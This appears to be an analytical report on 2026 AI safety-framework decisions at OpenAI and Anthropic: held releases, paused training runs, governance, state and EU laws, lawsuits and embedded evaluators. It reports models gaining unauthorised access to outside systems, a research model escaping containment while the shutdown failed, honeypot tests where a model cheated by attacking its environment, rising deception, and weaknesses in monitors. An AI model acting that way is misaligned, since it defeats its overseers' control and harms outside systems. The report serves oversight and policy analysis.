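A defender of the frameworks would emphasise Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-6 Astra. In all three cases, a clause applied and the company put new safeguards in place before the release. The delays were short or invisible, as they should be if a rule makes a company start work early. The number of holds is therefore a poor measure of a framework, because a company that prepares well will rarely need to hold back a release.

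The decisions to hold back or restrict Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra support the sceptics. Both decisions were expensive, and the frameworks did not clearly require either. Under the RSP, Anthropic could have sold Mythos Preview to anyone in April. The frameworks had missed important dangers that people at the companies acted on anyway. That reflects well on their judgement, but a company that holds a model back voluntarily can release it whenever it chooses. If Anthropic had ended the hold in May, no outsider could have shown that it broke a rule.

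The frameworks probably still influenced the Mythos decision. Anthropic ended that hold with classifiers, the kind of safeguard it had developed to meet ASL-3. Without that earlier work, the model might have stayed restricted for longer or been released with weaker protection. The November hold shows that Anthropic will delay some products for safety, but the company has published too little about the models and the standard they must meet for us to learn much from the hold about either the framework or the company's judgement.

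Tech Trenches argues, more cynically, that every warning from the companies in 2026 came close to a product launch or financing event. The blog points out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei first called for a slower pace, and Fable 5.2 ten days before the company's shares began trading. It admits that it cannot prove anyone planned the timing. Leading AI companies release models and raise money so often that almost any announcement will fall near one or the other.

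Products did keep shipping, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) made the same point about both companies in September: "neither is stopping". The frameworks are supposed to hold back a dangerous model while safer ones stay on sale, so this doesn't mean they failed. But it is a good reason not to describe a held release as a slowdown in AI development.

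In August, Anthropic had no plans to release its Model 2, but its staff were using it and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Keeping such a model from customers prevents them from misusing it, but doesn't reduce the risk that it misbehaves inside the company or speeds up the development of its successors. In November, according to Global News, Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, a step that addresses those risks more directly.

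## Training runs that were paused or delayed

A company that holds back a finished model can go on training the next one. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also paused or postponed some training. The pauses began in July, when both companies disclosed that their models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are not known to have announced anything comparable.

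| Company and dates | What stopped | What continued | Trigger | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, two weeks, apparently from July | RL training on the latest models intended for deployment | Some research workloads, under new controls | The July incident | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, from 7 August | Internal work with Astra that fell short of new security requirements | Astra training and evaluations that met them | OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capability | Each workload meets the requirements |
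| OpenAI, until 28 August | The largest planned RL run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | The July incident and the evidence about Astra | New safety and security requirements in place, and more evidence of alignment |
| Anthropic, several weeks, probably in August | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Other RL training | The July incidents | A new classifier, plus manual review for some environments |
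| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | RL training, evaluations and tool use by its most capable models | Existing products, and possibly pretraining | A research model got around the limits on its environment | Tested fixes and further simulated attacks |
| Anthropic, November 2026 to at least January 2027 | The start of pretraining for its next model | Work on existing models | No incident; Anthropic wanted better security and alignment | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress |

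### OpenAI's pauses in July and August

On 20 July, OpenAI shut down a computing service that it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. In another emergency measure, it stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI used the two-week pause in RL training to strengthen its research environments, attack them to look for weaknesses, and extend its monitoring to more training runs.

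OpenAI's two-week pause, the best-known of the year, was probably voluntary. OpenAI has not given its dates, but the Associated Press report *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) places the start in July, before OpenAI announced on 7 August that Astra might be Critical. If the pause began on the day of the shutdown, it was over by 3 August. Until the announcement, OpenAI had rated its models no higher than High for cybersecurity, and at that level the Preparedness Framework lets training continue with suitable security controls. The July incident arguably showed that the controls were unsuitable, but OpenAI did not give that as its reason for pausing.

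The measures of 7 August are much more closely tied to the framework. The night before, OpenAI had concluded from several days of internal tests and expert opinion that it could not rule out Critical capability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. The slowdown was less than the full halt that the framework prescribes for a model confirmed as Critical.

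On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause and said that its largest planned RL run was still on hold. Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were outstripping safety, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*. He thought the whole field would have to agree on safety standards, but said OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". Six months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause because it doubted that acting alone would help.

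### Why the largest run resumed

OpenAI ended the hold on 28 August, ten days after announcing it. It had planned to use smaller training runs to study how the models behaved, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that it had restarted the large run after introducing new safety and security requirements. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. The post did not include results from the smaller runs that were supposed to justify the restart.

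It did include alignment results for Astra. OpenAI had built a "honeypot" test, which gives a model a very hard task and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the systems around it. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests when OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. In another test, an automatic reviewer blocked one of Astra's actions, and Astra never tried to get around the block.

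These are good results for Astra, unless it recognised the tests. They are weaker evidence about the run OpenAI restarted, which was meant to produce later versions of Astra, because further RL can change how a model behaves. A month later OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. It is not clear whether that model came from the restarted run, but its failure shows that good behaviour in one version does not guarantee good behaviour in the next.

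### How OpenAI classified Astra

On 1 September, OpenAI also published its evidence that Astra had reached Critical. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have learned about some of those flaws from its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws, made public more recently, in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test while generating far less text, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had known about.

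OpenAI's experts also tested Astra on a browser and an operating system, both well protected. The model found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks.

A model can reach Critical by breaking into "many" hardened critical systems without human help. The published examples involve only a few systems, so OpenAI either had more evidence or judged that a model able to break into such difficult targets could also break into others. That inference is reasonable, though it was inconvenient for OpenAI because the classification brought stricter requirements shortly before a major launch.

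The order of events is harder to interpret. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, then announced on 1 September that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The same post said that safeguards for such a model must deal with both misuse by attackers and harmful actions the model takes by itself, which is the closest OpenAI had come to specifying the Critical standard missing from its framework. Because OpenAI announced the classification and the safeguards together, it was never required to stop developing a model that it had publicly confirmed was Critical.

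The 25 days between the warning and the classification fit two explanations. OpenAI may simply have needed the time to test Astra, and improved the safeguards while it did so. But a company could also delay confirming that a model is Critical until the safeguards are ready, which would make the instruction to halt meaningless.

### Anthropic's pause of higher-risk RL environments

On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused RL training of its unreleased models in higher-risk environments for several weeks. It used the time to build a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape an environment or probe it aggressively. A similar classifier, which Anthropic had already built for its evaluations, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

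Anthropic had to modify the classifier for training. If a model loses reward when the classifier catches it trying to misbehave, it may learn to avoid detection instead of learning not to try. Anthropic said it designed the training version to avoid creating that incentive, but did not explain how.

Anthropic had resumed most RL training by the time of the announcement. Some high-risk environments were still paused pending human review, and others pending an updated classifier. These conditions are more definite than OpenAI's because it is clear what has to happen before each group of environments can resume. But Anthropic did not say how many environments it had paused or how much of its training they accounted for, so the pause could have been a serious interruption or a fairly minor one.

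The RSP, which has no cybersecurity threshold, did not require this pause. Anthropic will therefore sometimes stop training when no rule requires it to.

The pause also fits poorly with Anthropic's argument to journalists in mid-August that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. If Anthropic paused its environments after disclosing its incidents on 30 July, and had restarted most of them by 31 August, the pause was probably under way or only just over when it made that argument. Anthropic could reply that it had paused only some environments, whereas OpenAI had stopped RL training on all its latest models intended for deployment. Still, its August statement gave no indication that it had paused anything.

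### OpenAI's September pause

On 20 September, a research model at OpenAI got around the limits on its training environment, and the company paused again. This pause covered training, evaluations and any use of tools by its most capable models, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

The incident tested OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts, published in August. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI had tightened its requirements before restarting the large run 23 days earlier, but the tighter requirements did not prevent the incident.

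OpenAI made the pause public on 25 September. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to have to pause again as AI developed. It decided to start a new run with better alignment training rather than resume training the model involved. Depending on how far that model's training had progressed, abandoning it may have cost more than the pause.

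During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and in how OpenAI had set up its own services. OpenAI fixed these, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and cut off internet access. It then "resumed reinforcement learning (RL) training and internal inference" on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That statement does not mention pretraining, which may have continued during the pause.

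Finding and fixing flaws is decent evidence that the environments improved, but it doesn't prove that no flaws are left. OpenAI concluded only that it had found no way for agents to reach the internet that was both trivial to exploit and hidden from its monitors. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, reviewed OpenAI's monitoring between 21 July and 11 August and found several weaknesses. OpenAI told them that it had patched the ones affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

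The framework arguably required at least part of this pause. Astra had been Critical since 1 September, so its safeguards had to keep the risk sufficiently low during development. After a model got around the containment and the shutdown failed, OpenAI could hardly be confident that the safeguards were doing this. It later described the pause as a decision it had made for safety, without citing this requirement.

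### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic, by contrast, delayed a run that had not yet started. It had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November but moved the start to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. According to Global News, Amodei said no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision.

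Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, but Anthropic had decided on it at least five weeks earlier, because its prospectus of 26 October mentioned a delay of more than a month. The decision therefore came before Anthropic told investors, on 10 November, that it had reached its AI research threshold. Crossing the threshold cannot have triggered the delay, although Anthropic may have expected to cross it.

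The RSP did not require this delay either, as far as outsiders can tell. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within about a week of Anthropic's newest models, so Anthropic would have struggled to show the clear lead that could oblige it to wait.

Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because leads in the industry are so short, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. If a company is three months ahead of its closest rival, a six-week delay uses up nearly half its lead. Amodei puts Chinese developers six to twelve months behind at best, so the same delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over them.

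However, the next model may be less than six weeks late. While pretraining waits, Anthropic can use the chips for other research, including experiments that make the later run more efficient. Researchers also keep improving their methods, so a run that starts in January can be better than one that started in November. The delay would slow Anthropic more if many of the people who design these runs were busy with security, and the company did move some of its pretraining staff to that work.

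### The 14-day wait before capability research

Amodei also announced that for 14 days after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and may lengthen the wait, which is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days he wants the law to require.

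The rule is meant to keep Anthropic from immediately using a new model to develop its successor. At the current pace of research, it would barely slow the company down, because staff can keep using the previous model while they wait. Suppose research goes 1.8 times as fast with the old model as it would without AI, and twice as fast with the new one. Over a 14-day wait, Anthropic makes 25.2 days' worth of unaided progress instead of 28. With the new model, it could make up the difference in 1.4 days. If a new model arrives every four months, the rule slows research by about 1%.

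The 14-day wait would matter much more if models could develop their successors by themselves. If each model could build a better one in 14 days, and no older model could do the work, the wait would double the length of every cycle. Amodei does not think models can do this yet but says they may be able to in the near future. He argues that waiting periods would keep such a process from "accelerating out of control". The rule therefore makes more sense as preparation for that situation than as a way to slow research now. It also gives staff two weeks to examine a model before it helps build anything, although they would probably have spent some of that time testing it anyway.

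The exemption for safety work is hard to apply because some safety projects also improve capabilities. If Anthropic asks a new model to repair faulty RL environments, the repairs count as safety work because they remove tasks that teach models to cheat, but the repaired tasks also teach the next model more about programming. Research into how models reason can likewise help a company detect deception or find a more efficient way to train. If Anthropic counted all such projects as safety work, the new model could start on much of the most useful research on its first day.

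In its compute figures, Anthropic counts work that advances safety and capabilities equally as capability research, and it could apply the same rule here. The environment repairs would then have to wait, but that would do little harm because the previous model could start on them. The exemption could be limited to work that is urgent or that only the new model can do, such as looking for flaws in the environment that contains it.

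The blog Tech Trenches objects that the company decides for itself what counts as safety work. The blogger runs coding agents under a file of written rules, and one agent broke a rule written in capital letters twice. He thinks the 14-day wait is a similar set of rules for a whole company. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge what counts as safety work, but the blog points out that he does not say anyone will check the 14 days or publish a log of which jobs used the new model. Anthropic plans to finish logging its AI development by January 2027, so an evaluator with access to those logs could check much of this. However, staff could still use what they learned from the new model during an exempt project in capability research, and no log would show that.

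### Whether the pauses were real sacrifices

Sceptics' first objection is that outsiders could see little. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic sets both the dates of its delay and the standard for ending it, and that nobody outside the company will see the day pretraining begins. The original schedule of OpenAI's largest RL run is also unknown. Several announcements also came late. OpenAI disclosed its two-week pause apparently after it had ended, and Anthropic disclosed its pause after most of the training had resumed. On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it had been training again since 1 October.

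The pauses also left much other work unaffected. Smaller experiments continued in August, and OpenAI released Astra six days after restarting its largest run. A pause may even ease a compute shortage, because chips that are not training models can serve customers. On 11 September, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that demand for Astra had left OpenAI so short of compute that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A pause may therefore set a lab back less than the lost training time suggests, though there is no sign that OpenAI paused to free up chips.

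*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the summer pauses "a good first step". Adler wanted predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify instead of "ad hoc decisions", and said that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. The September incident, which occurred less than three weeks after the article, supports his concern about the controls.

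The companies reply that even a short delay hurts them when rivals are so close. In a statement of 30 November, OpenAI wrote that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", which it did not quantify, and that it was making such decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards. Amodei supports slowing AI development, but he thinks stopping it is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might develop the technology first and the world would lose the benefits. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely.

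Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, but that rise does not show how much the delay cost. MSCI was adding the company to its global share indexes that day, so funds tracking those indexes had to buy the shares. Investors had also been able to read about the delay in the prospectus for a month.

Both sides could be right. A delay of a few weeks can hurt a company in a close race while barely affecting AI progress as a whole, particularly if its rivals keep going.

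### What the capability index can show

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. In November 2026 Epoch reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 169 and above the earlier trend. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, a five-point gain would take a little over four months, but the two models came out about two months apart.

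The index is good evidence that the best publicly available models kept improving quickly through the autumn, so the "pause" did not mean that AI progress had stopped.

The scores cannot show that the pauses had no effect, because nobody knows how high they would have been without the pauses. The expected effect is also too small to distinguish from the ordinary gaps between one release and the next. OpenAI's two-week and 11-day pauses total 25 days. Even if all its progress had stopped for that long, the company would have lost only about one point on the index at its earlier rate. The same calculation for Anthropic's six weeks gives a loss of about 1.6 points.

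Anthropic had already released Fable 5.2 when it announced the pretraining delay, so the November record does not show the delay's effect. The model that should have started training in November still has to go through pretraining, RL, testing and internal use before it is released and its score appears on the index. Even then, an outsider would need Anthropic's original schedule and an estimate of how good the model would have been to work out what the six weeks changed.

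## Who decides, who checks, and what happens when a rule is broken

OpenAI and Anthropic each decided for themselves when their training pauses could end. Their frameworks name the people who make such decisions. Since January 2026, California has been able to penalise large developers that break their own published rules.

### One release decision at three companies

Suppose a company plans to launch a model in a week. Its testers have just found that the model might help novices make a biological weapon. Its engineers think the safeguards are good enough, but they aren't certain.

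At OpenAI, the test results and a report on the safeguards go to the Safety Advisory Group, which can recommend a launch, more testing or stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision. Under the Preparedness Framework, leadership can reject the group's advice and accept the remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group, so the group cannot block a launch by delaying its advice. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms.

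Only the board of directors can overrule the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee may review decisions and ask for reports, but the framework doesn't require approval from the committee or the board before a launch. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, so many people at the company could find out if the chief executive overruled the group.

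At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Version 3.2, from April 2026, gave more influence to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic must now brief the Trust regularly, and the Trust can request an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewer. But an outside review takes weeks, so a request made a week before a launch would probably come too late to affect it. The Trust can veto a risk report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on what rivals are doing, because then both the Trust and the board must approve the report.

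Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 assigned decisions to internal councils, including an AGI Safety Council that also reviews how the company applies the framework. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) Under the September 2025 version, a governance body must accept the safety case before launch. This is stricter on paper than OpenAI's procedure, where the experts only advise. But the councils are part of Google, and Google DeepMind has no equivalent of Anthropic's Trust.

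### How staff can report a breach

Employees are often the only people who can tell that a company has broken its framework. At OpenAI, any employee can report a suspected violation, and the company promises to investigate and take "appropriate and proportional corrective action" if it confirms one. The framework doesn't commit OpenAI to publishing the outcome.

Anthropic updated its reporting policy in early 2026. It added more channels and a way to ask informally whether something might violate the RSP. Asking informally is useful because so much of the RSP now depends on judgement, and an employee who is unsure can ask without accusing anyone.

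Staff may still be afraid to speak to outsiders. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but either way the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking.

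California protects employees who report serious AI risks to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. That protection may not cover a conversation with a private evaluator.

### Telling a breach from a revision

A company breaches its framework if it does something the text in force at the time forbids, or fails to do something the text requires. If it first changes the text by the proper procedure and then acts under the new version, it has revised the framework rather than breached it, even if the change removes the substance of the original promise.

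Anthropic's October 2024 review of its first year under the RSP is a good test of this definition. Anthropic had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month limit, which was a clear but harmless breach. It had also replaced the autonomy tests named in the policy without amending the policy. Whether that was a breach depends on how one reads an ambiguous clause. The weak elicitation in some tests was potentially more serious than either because it could have hidden a dangerous ability, but it is harder to say when testing is weak enough to break a rule.

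Anthropic concluded that all these lapses posed minimal risk. It began tracking gaps in elicitation, and it doubled the interval between evaluations, which made the deadline easier to meet. The only penalty was embarrassment, and Anthropic deserves some credit for accepting it, because outsiders were unlikely to discover a three-day delay.

Anthropic revised its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. The old standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers Anthropic had to stop. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. If a skilled employee acting alone could have stolen the model's weights at release, Anthropic would have breached the old standard but not the new one. Outsiders do not know whether its security would have met the old standard.

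Anthropic logged the change publicly, as it did when it removed its promise to pause in February 2026. A count of breaches would not include either change, so readers have to compare versions of a company's framework to check whether it has kept its original promises.

### Late reports and compliance scores

Other companies have published safety reports late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 in what it called an experimental release, and published the model card, a short report on the model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for a final safety framework by three months. It released Grok 4 in July and published the model's safety report in August.

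xAI clearly broke a dated promise. The other two cases are more debatable, because Google and OpenAI had promised reports for important models and then argued that these releases did not count.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks such cases on a public dashboard. Its *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a consistent pattern in which companies set commitments aside when they conflict with releasing a model. However, the group looks for violations, so its list mostly contains violations and does not show how often companies kept commitments that conflicted with a release. OpenAI's delay of GPT-6 Astra is a counterexample to the pattern.

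In a more systematic study in 2025, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on an earlier set of promises, the eight voluntary commitments they had made to the White House from 2023 onwards. The researchers wrote a detailed rubric for each commitment and gave credit only for behaviour that companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

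These scores measure disclosure as much as compliance, so a company with excellent security that publishes nothing about it would get zero. The White House commitments set no capability thresholds and did not require companies to pause, so a high score does not show that a company follows its safety framework.

### What the laws add

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and avoid misleading the public about whether they do. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services an assessment of the risks from using their models, by default every three months, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

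Lawmakers had considered a tougher version. According to a California Assembly analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and excused false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. They also dropped a proposed requirement to publish risk assessments for models that a company uses internally. The state now gets confidential summaries of those assessments instead.

A fine of $1 million is tiny for these companies. Anthropic had $16.8 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every eight minutes. A lawsuit could still hurt, because it brings bad publicity and can force a company to hand over internal documents.

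SB 53 also lets companies weaken their frameworks. They must review the frameworks every year and publish any material change within 30 days, according to National Law Review. If the law had applied in May 2025, Anthropic could have relaxed its security standard, released Claude Opus 4 eight days later, and waited another 22 days to publish the change.

Companies can also choose which document the law binds them to. OpenAI chose its *Frontier Governance Framework*, in which it promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. That framework's top cybersecurity tier has almost the same wording as the Critical threshold in the Preparedness Framework, but it omits the instruction to halt development. So if OpenAI had ignored that instruction with Astra, California would have had trouble showing that the company broke the framework that the law enforces.

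Anthropic also has a separate compliance document for SB 53. Mowshowitz sees this as a sign that companies will write one text for the law and another "for real". A reasonable defence is that a company will promise less if it risks a fine for every promise it breaks, so a separate voluntary document may be the only way to preserve the stronger promises. But courts are then least likely to enforce the promises that matter most.

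New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which could have forced a company to hold back a release even if its own framework allowed it. Later amendments dropped the prohibition and brought the act close to California's law.

Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to hire independent auditors every year, starting in January 2028, to check whether they comply with their frameworks (National Law Review, *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, 2026). The full reports go to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, and the public gets redacted summaries. A ban on material misrepresentations about compliance starts a year earlier.

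The European Union's Code of Practice comes closest to requiring a pause. It is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must first reduce the risks, which may mean withholding or withdrawing the model. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk.

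The Code also comes closest to a rule about the share of resources that goes to safety. Signatories must give the people responsible for managing these risks appropriate staff, money and computing power. The Code does not set a percentage, so a company could comply by giving them 2% of its compute or 20%.

| Law | Must a company follow its own framework? | Does it require a pause? | Does it set a safety share? | Penalty |
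|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (January 2026) | Yes | No | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (January 2027) | Yes, on California's model | No | No | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois, SB 315 (in stages from January 2027) | Yes, with yearly audits from 2028 | No | No | Civil action by the attorney general |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (enforcement from August 2026) | Yes, for signatories | Only if the company judges the risk unacceptable | No, but resources must be appropriate | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

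The maximum European penalty is much larger than the American ones. It is 3% of revenue, or about $1 billion on the $33 billion that Anthropic took in during the first nine months of 2026.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that was the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project alleged OpenAI had not put in place the protections against a misbehaving model that its framework requires at that level.

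OpenAI replied that its framework was "ambiguous" and that it needed these protections only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out long sequences of actions without human direction. Its tests and experts had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on proxies.

The framework's text mostly supports the Midas Project. Its list of required safeguards for High in cybersecurity includes protection against misalignment before large-scale internal use. The adjacent description of the risk mentions long-range autonomy, but the list does not make it a condition. However, an appendix accepts a lack of autonomous ability as one way to show that a model won't cause severe harm by itself. OpenAI could therefore have argued that GPT-5.3-Codex met the requirement, rather than that the requirement did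 not apply. OpenAI's weak autonomy tests would have counted against either argument.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company may write almost any plan, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty is publicly known.

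This kind of dispute is probably more common than an open breach. A company can interpret a vague rule in whichever way lets it release a model, then clarify the text afterwards. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that co-sponsored SB 53, thought OpenAI should have either updated its plan before the release or admitted that it had not followed the plan.

### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July breach of Hugging Face. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. His office had opened an investigation and served a subpoena in September, and says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday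 Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026) describes a separate demand for information made by a coalition of 15 states.

California's suit against OpenAI relies on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* explains, rather than on SB 53. These older laws let Attorney General Bonta argue that OpenAI's conduct was itself dangerous, while SB 53 would require him to show that the company breached a specific duty, such as following its framework or reporting an incident.

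Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He says there were 80 known incidents. If the court counted each as one violation, OpenAI would owe only $200,000, though courts can count violations in ways that make the total much larger. His other demands are more serious. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, as Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports. If he wins, a court could set safeguards that OpenAI could not revise by itself.

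He also argues that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive. If the court agrees, companies may be held legally accountable for voluntary promises that are not in the frameworks they file under SB 53. That would encourage them to keep such promises but also to make fewer of them.

OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It also says it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July. Other labs' problems are no defense against the claim that OpenAI's testing was careless, but they are a reason to ask why California has sued only one company.

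### What embedded evaluators can see

In September 2026, Amodei and Altman both promised to admit embedded evaluators. These are outside assessors who have continuing access to a company's systems and staff, much as an employee does.

Before that, outsiders usually had much less to work with. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that evaluators often have little time and limited access to models and information, which makes their results less reliable. They also note that the EU Code asks companies to give "appropriate" access without defining the term. The first outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach had these problems. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three investigators initially had two days on site, later extended to six, and delegated much of the reading to AI agents whose output was often wrong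 or missed key details.

Anthropic has come fairly close to keeping its promise with METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks and incidents. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may publicly object to them without revealing the redacted material. Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, so these terms were probably hard to get.

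Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs approval to publish its findings. Anthropic also chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and will pay for its work. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, though some evaluators have argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Faculty would also struggle to qualify as an outside reviewer under the RSP, which rules out reviewers with a financial interest in Anthropic.

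On the day California sued, OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators. It said the evaluators would get some of the internal resources its researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September.

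| Evaluator | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months; OpenAI selects the staff it can speak to |
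| METR, at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run | One run; narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Analysing models' internal workings to monitor and debug training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

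The evaluators have much less access than an employee. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that they cannot read OpenAI's internal chat, and that none of the four projects covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He still welcomes the agreements because OpenAI chose credible partners and useful questions. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objects that OpenAI can approve the members of some teams and sets different terms for each team.

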